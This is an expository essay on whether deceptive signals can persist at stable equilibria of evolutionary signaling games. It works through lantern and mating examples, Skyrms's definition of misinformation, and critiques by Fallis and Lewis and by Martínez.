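# Can Deception Persist in Evolutionarily Stable Signaling Equilibria?

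## What is a signaling game, and when is its equilibrium stable?

A signaling game is a mathematical model of communication between a sender, who observes the state of the world, and a receiver, who does not. The sender produces a signal, and the receiver, seeing only that signal, chooses an act that affects them both. Biologists use these games to study alarm calls and courtship displays, economists to study honesty in advertising, and philosophers to study how signals acquire meaning.

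When the two parties want different things, a sender can benefit from a signal that pushes the receiver toward a false conclusion. For example, an animal may give an alarm call with no predator in sight and scare its rivals away from food. Philosophers have traditionally held that deception requires an intention to cause a false belief. Fallis and Lewis point out in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that this excludes creatures such as fireflies and butterflies, which have simply evolved to mislead. Many students of animal behavior therefore call a signal deceptive if it misleads the receiver and benefits the sender.

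But receivers adapt. An animal that flees at every false alarm goes hungry, so selection favors neighbors that take the call less seriously. Deception might therefore disappear once both sides have finished adapting to each other, depending on what "finished adapting" means and what counts as misleading. The first definition comes from game theory, and the second is the subject of most of the philosophical dispute that began with Brian Skyrms's book *Signals* (2010).

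### The Lewis game

The philosopher David Lewis (not the Lewis of Fallis and Lewis) introduced the signaling game in his 1969 book *Convention*. As *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language* (Pawlowitsch 2006) recounts, Lewis was answering an objection by W. V. Quine and others that languages cannot be conventions, because people could not have agreed on a first language without already having one. Lewis replied that a convention doesn't require agreement in words, as long as nobody gains by departing from it while everybody else keeps to it.

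Lewis's example was the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton (caretaker) of the Old North Church in Boston could see how the British army was setting out, and Paul Revere, who could not, had to raise the right alarm. According to *Communication and Representation* (2020), Lewis assumed that the two had common interests and common knowledge, and that both chose rationally.

The general game has a set of states, each with a prior probability, meaning its probability before anyone sends a signal. The sender has a set of signals with no built-in meaning, and the receiver has a set of acts. Each player has a payoff for every combination of state and act. In the basic version the signals are cheap talk, meaning they affect payoffs only through the receiver's act.

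Payoffs can be partial. In one table in *Communication and Representation*, two of the three acts each give both sides 5 in one state and 0 in the others, while the third gives 2 in its own state and 1 in the others. A receiver who is unsure of the state may choose an act like the third as a hedge, and a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's may want to keep the receiver unsure.

A sender's strategy gives, for each state, the probability of each signal. A receiver's strategy gives, for each signal, the probability of each act. A strategy is pure if all these probabilities are 0 or 1, and mixed otherwise. A mixed strategy can represent either a single individual who randomizes or a population in which different individuals have different fixed habits.

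Skyrms made the game evolutionary by replacing rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, as *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) describes. The players no longer need minds, because more successful behavior becomes more common, and that is enough to shape the rules that both sender and receiver follow.

### Two lanterns, three habits

Suppose the British come by land with probability 0.6 and by sea with probability 0.4. Revere can prepare for a land march or for a crossing. If his preparation fits the route, he and the sexton each get 1; otherwise each gets 0.

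What Revere should believe after seeing the lanterns depends on the sexton's habits, and Bayes' rule gives the answer:

$$P(S_i \mid M_j)=\frac{P(S_i)\,P(M_j \mid S_i)}{\sum_k P(S_k)\,P(M_j \mid S_k)}$$

Here $S_i$ is a state and $M_j$ a signal. The numerator is how often that state and that signal occur together, and the denominator is how often the signal occurs at all.

If the sexton hangs one lantern for land and two for sea, he uses a separating strategy, in which each state has its own signal. Revere always learns the state and prepares correctly, so both men get a payoff of 1. The reverse code would work equally well, which is why Lewis called the signals' meanings conventional.

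If the sexton hangs one lantern whatever he sees, he is pooling the states. When Revere sees one lantern, he still puts the probability of a land march at 0.6, so he does best to prepare for land every night, and both men get an average payoff of 0.6.

Now suppose the sexton is careless. He always hangs one lantern for land, but on sea nights he hangs one or two with equal probability. This is partial pooling. The probability of one lantern is now 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the probability of land given one lantern is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Two lanterns still mean sea for certain. Revere's best response is to prepare for land on one lantern and for sea on two, which gives both men an average payoff of 0.8.

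| Sexton's habit | Probability of land after one lantern | Average payoff to each | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating | 1 | 1 | Yes, strict |
| Partial pooling | 0.75 | 0.8 | No |
| Pooling | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes, not strict |

Revere is calibrated in all three cases, meaning that his probabilities after each signal match how often each state occurs when that signal is sent. The careless sexton hangs one lantern on 80 nights in a hundred, and the British come by land on 60 of those 80, so Revere gives a land attack a 75% probability when he sees one lantern. A population of receivers that has lived with the careless sexton long enough will respond as if it had calculated this probability, even if no receiver has.

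### Equilibrium, and why an idle signal matters

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The separating pair is an equilibrium. So is the pooling pair, provided Revere prepares for land whatever he sees. The sexton gains nothing by hanging a second lantern that Revere will ignore, and Revere gains nothing by responding to lanterns that carry no information. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. The careless pair is not an equilibrium, because the sexton could raise his payoff from 0.8 to 1 by hanging the second lantern on every sea night.

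A strict equilibrium must meet a stronger condition, that any change by one side leaves that side worse off. The separating pair meets it, but the pooling pair does not. The sexton could switch to two lanterns every night at no loss, and Revere could change his plans for a second lantern at no loss because he never sees one. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what Revere should believe if he did see one, because the calculation would divide zero by zero. In a cheap-talk game, one unused signal is enough to break strictness, because the receiver can always change the response to that signal without changing the payoff.

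These neutral changes can destabilize the pooling equilibrium. Suppose Revere's successors drift into preparing for a crossing whenever they see two lanterns. Any sexton who then hangs two lanterns on sea nights does better than his colleagues, so his strategy spreads.

Costs can make an equilibrium without communication strict. In an example from *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms 2008), one of the two signals costs the sender 0.3, and attending to signals costs the receiver 0.1. If the prior probability of the first state is 1/3, there is a strict equilibrium in which the sender always uses the free signal and the receiver always does the second act. The signal carries no information, but either player would do worse by deviating alone.

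### What evolution can hold in place

John Maynard Smith and George Price gave the standard test for evolutionary stability in 1973, and Skyrms restates it in the "Evolution" chapter of *Signals*. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every rare mutant strategy M, either S does better against S than M does, or the two do equally well against S and S does better against M than M does against itself.

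Neutral stability relaxes the last clause, so that S need only do at least as well against M as M does against itself. Selection then cannot spread the mutants or remove them, so their numbers can drift. Pawlowitsch ranks the conditions from strongest to weakest as strict equilibrium, evolutionary stability, neutral stability, and equilibrium, with each implying the next.

In games where the players have distinct roles, the first two conditions coincide. The economist Reinhard Selten proved this in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts*, a working paper (Selten, 1978) published in 1980. A short proof by Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, carries over directly to signaling. Suppose every individual sometimes sends and sometimes receives, and some other way of receiving does exactly as well against the natives' way of sending. A mutant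 that receives in this other way but sends as the natives do ties with them when its partner is a native, so the second clause has to decide. But a receiver's payoff depends on how its partner sends, and mutants send exactly as natives do, so the mutant ties again and selection does not act against it. Evolutionary stability therefore requires that no such alternative exist for either role, which is the definition of strictness. Conversely, a strict equilibrium is evolutionarily stable because it satisfies the first clause against every mutant.

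In the Hawk-Dove game, a model of animals contesting a resource, adding roles can make a stable mixture of strategies unstable. With the payoffs Skyrms uses, two Hawks get 0 each, two Doves get 2 each, and a Hawk that meets a Dove gets 3 and leaves the Dove 1. Without roles, playing Hawk half the time is evolutionarily stable. Suppose instead that one animal in each contest owns the territory and the other is an intruder. A mutant that plays Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder earns 1.5 against the half-and-half natives, the same as they earn against each other. Against its own kind it earns 2, while natives earn only 1.5 against it. The mutant therefore spreads, and the mixture is no longer evolutionarily stable.

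Geritz concludes that an evolutionarily stable strategy in a game with roles is always pure. A player that mixes must get the same payoff from each option it mixes, and that tie rules out evolutionary stability. If a sender uses a signal honestly most of the time and dishonestly some of the time in the same state, its strategy is mixed, so the equilibrium can be neutrally stable at best. Fallis and Lewis's main example of deception at equilibrium is of this kind. The argument does not rule out patterns in which each state always produces the same signal.

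With pure common interest and equal numbers of states, signals and acts, the only evolutionarily stable outcomes are the perfect separating codes. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, notes that they are also the only strict equilibria. With three or more states, partial pooling can still be stable in a weaker sense. Pawlowitsch examines a sender who uses signals 1 and 2 interchangeably for state 1 and signal 3 for both state 2 and state 3, paired with a receiver who takes signals 1 and 2 to mean state 1 and guesses between states 2 and 3 on signal 3. They succeed two times in three. A mutant that used signal 2 for state 2 could do better with its own kind, but it and the natives would misread each other, so the equilibrium is neutrally stable. Without the redundancy, when signal 2 is unused and the receiver never guesses state 2, the same mutant loses nothing against natives, succeeds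 every time with its own kind, and invades.

### How a population gets there

These definitions compare payoffs at a point and leave out the process of change. The usual model of the process is the replicator dynamics, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. If $x$ is the share of a population using some strategy, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x\,[\text{fitness of the strategy}-\text{average fitness}]$$

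A strategy spreads when it does better than average and shrinks when it does worse. Suppose the careless sexton faces a population of receivers. Half follow the lanterns and earn 0.8, and half always prepare for land and earn 0.6. The average is 0.7, so the share of lantern-followers grows by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.05 per unit of time. The equation also describes people imitating successful neighbors, and Skyrms notes that it is a limiting case of reinforcement learning, in which an individual repeats what has worked.

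Skyrms explains dynamic stability with a marble. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a push, just as a population at an evolutionarily stable strategy returns to it after a small disturbance under the replicator dynamics. A marble on a flat table stays near where the push leaves it, which corresponds to neutral stability. A marble on top of an upturned bowl rolls away, which corresponds to instability.

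Where a population ends up depends on more than which equilibria are stable. With two equally likely states and common interests, almost every starting point leads to a perfect code. When one state is more likely than the other, pooling can persist. *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, another chapter of Skyrms's *Signals*, gives an example in which one state has probability 0.9. Receivers who ignore the signals and always act for the likely state earn 0.9. If half the senders always send one signal and half always send the other, a mutant receiver who follows the signals earns only 0.5.

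Even a little mutation can make pooling unstable. Josef Hofbauer and Simon Huttegger calculated that, with small and equal mutation rates on both sides, the pooling outcome becomes stable only when the likelier state has a probability above roughly 0.78. In the lantern game, where that probability is 0.6, pooling would collapse. For three equally likely states, Kevin Zollman's simulations without mutation ended in partial pooling 4.7% of the time, while simulations with mutation rates of 1% and 0.1% always reached a code close to perfect. Flat-table stability may not last long in a population that keeps producing variants, so any claim that a deceptive equilibrium is "stable" needs to specify the kind of stability.

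### Benefit compared with what?

If deception has to benefit the sender, something must serve as the comparison. Three baselines recur in the literature, and they can disagree.

- **No signal.** The receiver acts on the priors alone and picks the best single act. Shea and colleagues measure the usefulness of signals from this point.
- **The equilibrium.** Each side gets what it earns once neither can gain by changing alone. A sender who departs from the pattern gains only if the departure pays more than this.
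- **Full disclosure.** The receiver knows the state for certain and does what is best for the receiver. Fallis and Lewis read Skyrms as judging benefit and harm by this standard.

A game from Fallis and Lewis illustrates the disagreement. In it, a species has equal numbers of terrestrial and amphibious females, and a male chooses whether to mate on dry land, in the water or on the beach. The table lists the female's payoff first.

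| Female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Amphibious | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

With no signal, the male picks the beach, where his expected payoff is 6 compared with 5 elsewhere, and the female gets 12. If females reveal their type, terrestrial females end up on dry land and amphibious ones in the water, which gives females 6 on average and males 10. This is not an equilibrium, because an amphibious female could get 4 instead of 0 by using the terrestrial signal. It is an equilibrium for both types to send the same signal, which gives females 12 and males 6, as when there is no signal.

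Whether an amphibious female benefits from passing for terrestrial depends on the baseline. Her payoff of 4 is 4 more than she would get from full disclosure but 8 less than she would get from silence. Fallis and Lewis use a similar case to argue that beating full disclosure is too weak a test, because it does not explain why a sender would keep up the behavior when saying nothing would triple her payoff. The answer also depends on whether one compares payoffs in the particular state or averages over all states, since a strategy can have a high average payoff and still do badly in one state.

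### The bad nights

The careless sexton already shows how a signal can mislead a receiver who has made no mistake. When Revere sees one lantern on a sea night, the probability he assigns to a crossing falls from 0.4 to 0.25. This moves him away from the truth, even though he is responding correctly to the sexton's overall habits. Over all nights the lanterns help him, raising the average probability he assigns to the true state from 0.52 to 0.70. But he cannot distinguish a land night with one lantern from a sea night with one lantern, and no further adaptation on his part will change that.

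The sexton is also harmed on the bad nights, so he has every reason to change his behavior. A sender whose interests differ from the receiver's might benefit from them. Can such a pattern be a stable equilibrium when the receiver has adapted to the pattern as a whole but still makes mistakes in individual cases?

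## Can both sides gain from a signal that carries misinformation?

Skyrms argues in *Signals* that there is a stable pattern in which both sides gain from a signal that carries misinformation. In his example game, the receiver has fully adapted, and both sides do better on average than they would with no signal. His critics mostly accept the game theory but deny that the signal misleads anyone.

### The beach signal

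Fallis and Lewis retell Skyrms's game as another version of the mating story, with three kinds of female in equal numbers. Terrestrial females can mate on dry land or on the beach, amphibious females in the water or on the beach, and purely aquatic females only in the water. The female is the sender, and her payoff is listed first.

| Female | Dry land (A1) | Water (A2) | Beach (A3) |
|---|---|---|---|
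| Terrestrial (S1) | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious (S2) | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Purely aquatic (S3) | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Both sexes agree about where an aquatic female should mate. The other two kinds of female much prefer the beach. The male does slightly better than on the beach if he mates with a terrestrial female on dry land or an amphibious one in the water, but he gets nothing if he takes the terrestrial female to the water or the amphibious one to dry land.

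Without a signal, the male goes to the water because his average payoff there is 6.7, compared with 5.3 on the beach and 3.3 on dry land. In Skyrms's equilibrium, terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal and aquatic females use another. After the shared signal, the male is equally likely to be facing either kind. He goes to the beach, which gives him 8 for certain, while dry land and water would each give him 5 on average. After the other signal, he goes to the water. The clearest names for the two signals are the beach signal and the water signal, after where he goes.

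| Female | No signal | Skyrms's equilibrium | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 0, 0 | 10, 8 | 2, 10 |
| Amphibious | 2, 10 | 10, 8 | 2, 10 |
| Purely aquatic | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Average | 4, 6.7 | 10, 8.7 | 4.7, 10 |

Both sides gain from the signals on average, females by 6 and males by 2. The male's gain comes entirely from terrestrial females, because without signals he would take them to the water and get nothing. With amphibious females he loses 2, because the water was already the right place to take them.

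If exactly two signals are available, the equilibrium is strict. A terrestrial female who switched to the water signal would get a payoff of 0 instead of 10, and an amphibious one would get 2. An aquatic female who switched to the beach signal would get 0. The male's payoff would drop from 8 to 5 if he went anywhere but the beach after the beach signal, and from 10 to 0 if he went anywhere but the water after the water signal. Every deviation lowers the deviator's payoff, so by Selten's result the equilibrium is evolutionarily stable.

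As in the lantern game, the equilibrium would no longer be strict if there were an unused third signal. But no change in how males respond to that signal can give a female a reason to switch to it, since every kind of female already gets 10, the highest payoff in the game. The pattern also remains neutrally stable. A mutant can tie with the natives only by producing the same matings when it meets them. The two partners' payoffs in those matings already have the largest possible sum for each kind of female (18, 18 and 20), so mutants cannot do better among themselves. The third signal does allow drift in how females divide their signals, and Fallis and Lewis describe a randomized version of the equilibrium that uses this freedom.

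### Why Skyrms calls it deception

Skyrms defines deception in terms of misinformation. In his sense, a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. In the passage that Fallis and Lewis quote, he is willing to call misinformation deception when it "is sent systematically and benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver."

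The beach signal meets all of these conditions. When an amphibious female gives it, the probability that she is terrestrial rises from 1/3 to 1/2, though she isn't. When a terrestrial female gives it, the probability that she is amphibious rises by the same amount. Females of both kinds give it every time, so the misinformation is systematic. Compared with full disclosure, Skyrms's baseline, the female gets 10 instead of 2, and the male gets 8 instead of 10.

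The "or" in the definition of misinformation matters here because the signal also raises the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 1/2. A signal can therefore be informative and misinformative at once, and this is common when there are three or more states.

Skyrms knew that his notion of misinformation was broad. As Birch (2019) explains in *Altruistic Deception*, it covers any signal that is useful but ambiguous, even when the ambiguity arises only because the sender has too few signals. A bird with two alarm calls and three predators has to use one call for two of them, and nobody would want to call that deceptive. To exclude such cases, Skyrms adds the conditions that the signal benefits the sender and does so at the receiver's expense. But he says in a footnote that "not much hangs" on whether the receiver has to lose, and suggests the terms strong deception for when the receiver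 loses and weak deception for when that condition is dropped.

The females in Skyrms's equilibrium have enough signals to tell the male all he needs to know. With two signals and three kinds of female, some pooling is unavoidable, but water is his best choice for both amphibious and aquatic females, so a code that separated terrestrial females from the rest would give him a payoff of 10 every time. The females instead group the kinds differently because they do better that way.

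Whether the deception is strong depends on the baseline. Compared with full disclosure, the male loses 2 with both kinds of female that use the beach signal. Compared with silence, he gains on average but still loses with amphibious females.

### The claim against Kant

In the *Groundwork*, Immanuel Kant argued that a policy of lying whenever it benefits the liar could not be universal. As Fallis (2015) summarizes the argument in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, the policy would be self-defeating if everyone followed it. Nobody would believe anyone, so lying would no longer benefit the liar.

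Other philosophers, including Michael Ruse and Elliott Sober, had already replied that universal deception is not logically contradictory. Skyrms also wanted to show that it could be "evolutionarily consistent in the sense of being an equilibrium." The game above doesn't quite do this, because the water signal is honest. Only aquatic females send it, so it raises the probability of the true state to 1 and lowers the others to 0. Skyrms therefore modified the game so that every signal excludes some false states but makes another false state more probable.

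Another, very simple game has the same feature. Suppose there are two lakes, each with equal numbers of terrestrial and amphibious females and no aquatic ones. If a male goes to the wrong lake, he and the female he was looking for both get nothing. At the right lake, the payoffs are those in the table above. Each lake has its own signal, which every female there gives whichever kind she is, and the male responds by going to that lake's beach. Females always get 10 and males get 8.

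Every signal in this game is deceptive every time it is sent, by Skyrms's definition. An amphibious female's signal at the north lake raises the probability that she is a terrestrial female there from 1/4 to 1/2. She gets 10 instead of 2, and the male gets 8 instead of 10. The equilibrium is strict because a female who gave the other lake's signal would get nothing, and a male who left the beach would average at most 5.

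The signals remain useful, so this deception doesn't defeat itself in the way Kant expected. A male who ignored them would pick the wrong lake half the time and get an average payoff of 4 instead of 8. A male who follows them doesn't know which kind of female he will meet, but he always learns which lake to go to, and that is enough reason to keep following them.

It is also hard to find a lie in the game, since every female gives the correct lake and leaves out her type. In a review of *Signals*, Paternotte similarly objects that Skyrms himself describes the signals in his modified game as half-truths, which are not completely deceptive. Skyrms's definition also drops the intention to deceive, which Kant had in mind. Both points hold for Kant's idea of deception, but neither settles whether the signals are deceptive in the biologists' sense, which doesn't depend on intentions.

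In *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, a dissertation that Skyrms advised, McWhirter replaces Skyrms's definition of deception with one that accounts for the population in which the signal occurs. The new definition also allows universal deception in equilibrium, so the case against Kant doesn't depend on Skyrms's definition alone.

### The empty cup

The main objection to Skyrms is that the beach signal doesn't mislead. Fallis and Lewis argue for this with a shell game. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find it empty, so your probabilities for the three cups go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0).

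If a ball is hidden under one of three cups and you see that the third is empty, you know one place where the ball isn't, and nobody would say that the empty cup misled you. Yet if the ball is under the second cup, the probability of a false location, the first cup, has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. The beach signal produces the same shift when an amphibious female gives it, so if the empty cup doesn't mislead, neither does the beach signal.

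This problem arises whenever evidence rules out one state but leaves two or more. The probabilities of the remaining states must rise so that the total stays at one, and at least one of those states is false. Under Skyrms's definition, ruling out a possibility is therefore misinformation unless only the true state remains.

Fallis and Lewis also show that the definition gives strange results for sequences of evidence. Suppose three states start out equally likely and the first is true. Evidence that raises the first two to 40% each and lowers the third to 20% is misinformation, because the second state, which is false, has become more probable. Later evidence that restores the equal odds is also misinformation, because it makes the third state more probable. If the later evidence instead takes the first state to 50% and the others to 25% each, it is still misinformation, since the third state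 has risen from 20%. But in this second case, the two steps together raise the true state from 1/3 to 1/2 and lower both false ones, which is clearly an improvement.

Fallis and Lewis propose to call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. The Brier score, one measure of accuracy, adds up the squared differences between each state's probability and its truth value, which is 1 for the true state and 0 for the others. For the beach signal it falls from 0.67 to 0.5, and lower is better. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability of the true state, and it falls from 1.58 bits to 1 bit. Philosophers disagree about which measure is best, but Fallis and Lewis point out that the beach signal improves accuracy on all the measures on offer.

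On this view the females are withholding information, since they could have let the male know which of the two kinds he was facing and didn't. Shea and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the beach signal and called it strategic withholding. Fallis likewise argues that the signals in the modified game leave the receiver less informed than she could have been but don't misinform her, so Kant would not have recognized the game as deception.

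The shell-game objection succeeds against Skyrms's notion of misinformation, but receivers care about more than accuracy. An amphibious female's beach signal makes the male's probabilities more accurate but lowers his payoff by 2 compared with silence. Martínez remarks that Skyrms's test and Fallis and Lewis's test both ignore payoffs, and that a distorted picture of the stakes may matter more to a receiver than a distorted picture of the probabilities.

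### What the objection costs

Mimicry is the hard case for Fallis and Lewis. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of *Photinus* females and eat the *Photinus* males that fly down to them, which should count as deception if anything in nature does.

Suppose that a *Photinus* female is waiting at 15% of the places a male passes, a *Photuris* female at 5%, and neither at the remaining 80%, and that both kinds of female always flash. After a flash, the probability of a *Photinus* female is 75% and that of a *Photuris* female 25%. The flash rules out the empty places but leaves the ratio of mates to predators at three to one. When the flash comes from a predator, the probability of a predator rises from 5% to 25%, so an adapted male is closer to the truth than before, even though he gets eaten.

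Fallis and Lewis accept that the flash is merely sneaky at equilibrium, not misleading. They say it was misleading when the mimicry first evolved, because it made a mate seem much more likely than a predator. They quote the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's line that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth" in reply to Skyrms, who had called the flash a half-truth.

In a later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis concede that mimicry is a prototypical example of animal deception, and they offer a new account of what signals mean on which the mimic's victim is misled after all. The shell-game argument shows that the victim's probabilities have improved, but even its inventors no longer think this settles whether he has been deceived.

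Another response is to drop the requirement that deception must mislead. Fallis concedes that Skyrms has shown universal deception to be possible in an important sense of the word that Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan defended in 1977. In this sense, preventing someone from ending up better informed is enough to deceive them. The females with the beach signal and the firefly both do this.

The problem with the wider sense of deception is that it covers many other cases too. In the earlier game with two kinds of female, pooling kept the male uninformed and doubled the females' payoff compared with disclosure, so in the wider sense they deceived him with a signal that carried no information. If that counts as deception, universal deception is easy to find, and Kant's claim was never about anything so common. According to Fallis and Lewis, most philosophers who write on deception would say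 that such a male is ignorant rather than deceived.

### Deception as cooperation?

Martínez objects instead to the idea that the sender is manipulating the receiver, and does not dispute Skyrms's definition. He argues that sender and receiver jointly run a communication channel that turns states into acts, and that it makes little sense to call one signal manipulative without looking at the whole code.

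His tool is rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect communication. It starts by measuring how bad each outcome is for each side, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$d_{ij}=\frac{p_{\max}-p_{ij}}{p_{\max}-p_{\min}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is a player's payoff when the state is $i$ and the act is $j$, and $p_{\max}$ and $p_{\min}$ are that player's highest and lowest payoffs. In Skyrms's game payoffs run from 0 to 10, so a payoff of 10 has a distortion of 0, a payoff of 8 has 0.2, and a payoff of 2 has 0.8. The rate-distortion function then gives the least information that must pass from states to acts if the average distortions are to stay within chosen limits, $D_S$ for the sender and $D_R$ for the receiver:

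$$R(D_S,D_R)=\min I(S;A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar d_S\le D_S,\ \ \bar d_R\le D_R$$

$I(S;A)$ is the mutual information between states and acts, the number of bits by which knowing the act reduces uncertainty about the state. The function depends only on the payoffs and the prior probabilities, so it describes the problem the two sides face before either has settled on a strategy.

In Skyrms's equilibrium, the average distortion is 0 for the senders (the females) and 0.133 for the receiver (the male). This point lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which neither side can do better unless the other does worse. The channel carries 0.92 bits, the most that any point on the surface requires. The male could reach his own best outcome with the same amount of information. The females therefore provide as much as he could use, but about a distinction that matters less to him.

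The male's best outcome is also an equilibrium. Terrestrial females send a signal that leads to dry land, and amphibious and aquatic females share the water signal. With exactly two signals, this equilibrium is also strict. It gives males 10 and females 4.7, and like the first equilibrium it pools two states. When an amphibious female gives the water signal, she raises the probability that she is aquatic from 1/3 to 1/2, which is misinformation in Skyrms's sense. But there is no deception, because she gets 2, the same as under full disclosure.

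Davis, in *Comment on 'Deception as Cooperation'*, explains why the females don't abandon an arrangement that suits them so badly. If an amphibious female started using the terrestrial females' signal while males still read it in the old way, she would end up on dry land with nothing. Switching to the beach would require both females and males to act differently.

A population that starts without communication can evolve toward either arrangement, and chance determines which side does better. Suppose every female gives the water signal and every male goes to the water, whatever he sees. If males drift into responding to an unused signal by going to the beach, terrestrial and amphibious females both gain by adopting it, and the population evolves toward Skyrms's equilibrium. If males drift into responding to it by going to dry land, only terrestrial females gain, and the population evolves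 toward the arrangement males prefer.

A receiver can't deceive a sender, but it can manipulate one by granting or withholding acts, as a male does when he never goes to the beach. Martínez concludes from this mirror image that either the receiver manipulates the sender in the second equilibrium or there is no manipulation in either. The symmetry holds for payoffs but is less convincing for deception, because a female knows what kind she is under both arrangements, while the male is uncertain about something that matters to him only under the first.

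The compromises between the two equilibria form a straight line, along which females lose 4 units of payoff for every 1 that males gain. Martínez takes the midpoint, where each side gets a payoff halfway between its best and worst on the line, and shows that it too involves deception by Skyrms's definition. In the code Martínez gives for the midpoint, terrestrial females use a dry-land signal 30% of the time and the beach signal 70% of the time. Amphibious females use the water signal 70% of the time and the beach signal 30% of the time. Aquatic females always use the water signal.

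| Arrangement | Females | Males | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 4 | 6.7 | Yes, not strict |
| Skyrms's equilibrium | 10 | 8.7 | Yes, strict with two signals |
| Midpoint | 7.3 | 9.3 | No |
| Males' favorite | 4.7 | 10 | Yes, strict with two signals |

At the midpoint, 70% of beach signals come from terrestrial females. When an amphibious female gives the beach signal, the probability that she is amphibious, given the signal, falls from 0.33 to 0.3, and her payoff is 10 instead of 2. Her signal is deceptive by Skyrms's definition. It is also misleading by Fallis and Lewis's stricter test, because it worsens the Brier score by 0.313. Martínez lists the water signal as deceptive too, but it leads males where they would go if they knew the truth, so females gain nothing from it by Skyrms's baseline. Despite the deceptive beach signal, the code as a whole favors neither side.

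A fair arrangement can contain deception. Birch describes pied babblers, birds whose fledglings associate a purring call with food. After an alarm, adults give the call with no food around, and the fledglings follow them away from the predator. Birch counts this as deception, and the fledglings are better off for it. Martínez has shown that Skyrms's definition of deception doesn't pick out exploitation. That is a good reason to distinguish deception from exploitation, but not a strong objection to the definition.

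The midpoint also isn't stable, as Martínez acknowledges. An amphibious female gets 2 when she uses the water signal and 10 when she uses the beach signal, so she gains by always using the beach signal. Terrestrial females also gain by always using it. Once they all do, the population is back at Skyrms's equilibrium, where the beach signal comes equally often from both kinds and no longer lowers the probability of the true state. Females in this game gain when the male can't choose between dry land and water, and he is most undecided when the two kinds of female are equally likely.

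## Can a stable equilibrium contain signals that really mislead?

Skyrms's beach signal withholds information but doesn't mislead under the accuracy test of Fallis and Lewis. Misleading signals are easy to find in populations that are still adapting but harder to find at a stable equilibrium, and a short proof nearly rules them out at a strict equilibrium.

### A limit on strict equilibria

Because a sender never mixes at a strict equilibrium, each signal comes from a fixed set of states, which always produce it, and from no others. Call the signal $M$ and the set $T$. For any state $s$ in $T$, Bayes' rule reduces to

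$$P(s \mid M)=\frac{P(s)}{P(T)}\ \ge\ P(s)$$

because $P(T)$ cannot exceed 1. The true state is always in $T$, since the sender would otherwise have sent something else. So at a strict equilibrium a signal never lowers a calibrated receiver's probability for the true state, and it raises that probability unless every state shares the signal. As with the empty cup, the states outside $T$ drop to zero and the ones inside keep their old ratios.

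Bruner (2015), in *Disclosure and Information Transfer in Signaling Games*, argues that deception is possible at equilibrium even when signals cannot be faked. Fallis and Lewis reject his example for the same reason they reject Skyrms's.

The proof is about the probability of the true state. A signal can raise that probability and still make the male's beliefs less accurate overall by one measure, the Brier score. Suppose that in Skyrms's game 1/7 of females are terrestrial, 3/7 amphibious and 3/7 aquatic. After the beach signal the male still goes to the beach, where his expected payoff is 8, compared with 7.5 in the water, so the equilibrium stays strict. When a terrestrial female gives the signal, the probability that she is terrestrial rises from 1/7 to 1/4, but the probability that she is amphibious rises from 3/7 to 3/4. The Brier score gets slightly worse, going from 1.10 to 1.13,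 while the logarithmic score improves from 2.8 bits to 2. Fallis and Lewis hold that eliminating a false possibility is always progress, so on their view the Brier score gives the wrong result here.

Apart from that quibble, the proof fails in three situations: when noise corrupts signals in transit, when senders use mixed strategies, and when the receiver cares about a broader fact than the exact state.

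### Noise

Suppose the sexton keeps to the separating code, but whenever he hangs two lanterns, the wind has a one in ten chance of blowing one out. Out of a hundred nights, Revere sees a single lantern on 60 land nights and 4 sea nights. A single lantern therefore lowers his probability of a crossing from 40% to about 6%, and on those 4 nights it badly misleads him. The equilibrium is still strict, because either man would do worse by changing his habits.

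Suppose a sender has two signals that don't affect payoffs directly, and each is received correctly more than half the time. The sender can strictly prefer to send one of them only if it does better when the receiver sees that one, so any error that swaps the signals leaves the sender worse off. Noise can mislead the receiver at a strict equilibrium, but in games like this it does so by accident and harms the sender, which nobody in this debate would call deception.

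### A misleading signal that earns nothing extra

Fallis and Lewis get a misleading signal by having some females randomize between signals. In their version of Skyrms's game, females have three signals. Terrestrial females send signal 1 with probability 7/9 and signal 2 with probability 2/9. Amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females always send signal 3.

A male who sees signal 1 believes there is a 7/9 chance that the female is terrestrial. Dry land would give him an average payoff of 7.8, but the beach gives him 8 for certain, so he goes to the beach. By symmetry, he also goes to the beach after signal 2. Females of both types get 10, and no one can gain by changing strategy alone.

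When an amphibious female sends signal 1, the probability that she is amphibious falls from 1/3 to 2/9. The probability that she is aquatic, which is also false, falls to zero, so it takes an argument to show that the male becomes less accurate overall. Fallis and Lewis compare both distributions with a third, in which she is terrestrial with probability 2/3 and amphibious with probability 1/3. The male's starting point of equal thirds is at least as accurate as this third distribution, since it gives the truth the same probability and spreads the error more evenly. His probabilities after signal 1 are less accurate than the third distribution, since they give less probability to the truth and more to the false terrestrial type. Signal 1 therefore makes him less accurate overall. His inaccuracy as measured by the Brier score also rises, from 0.67 to 1.21.

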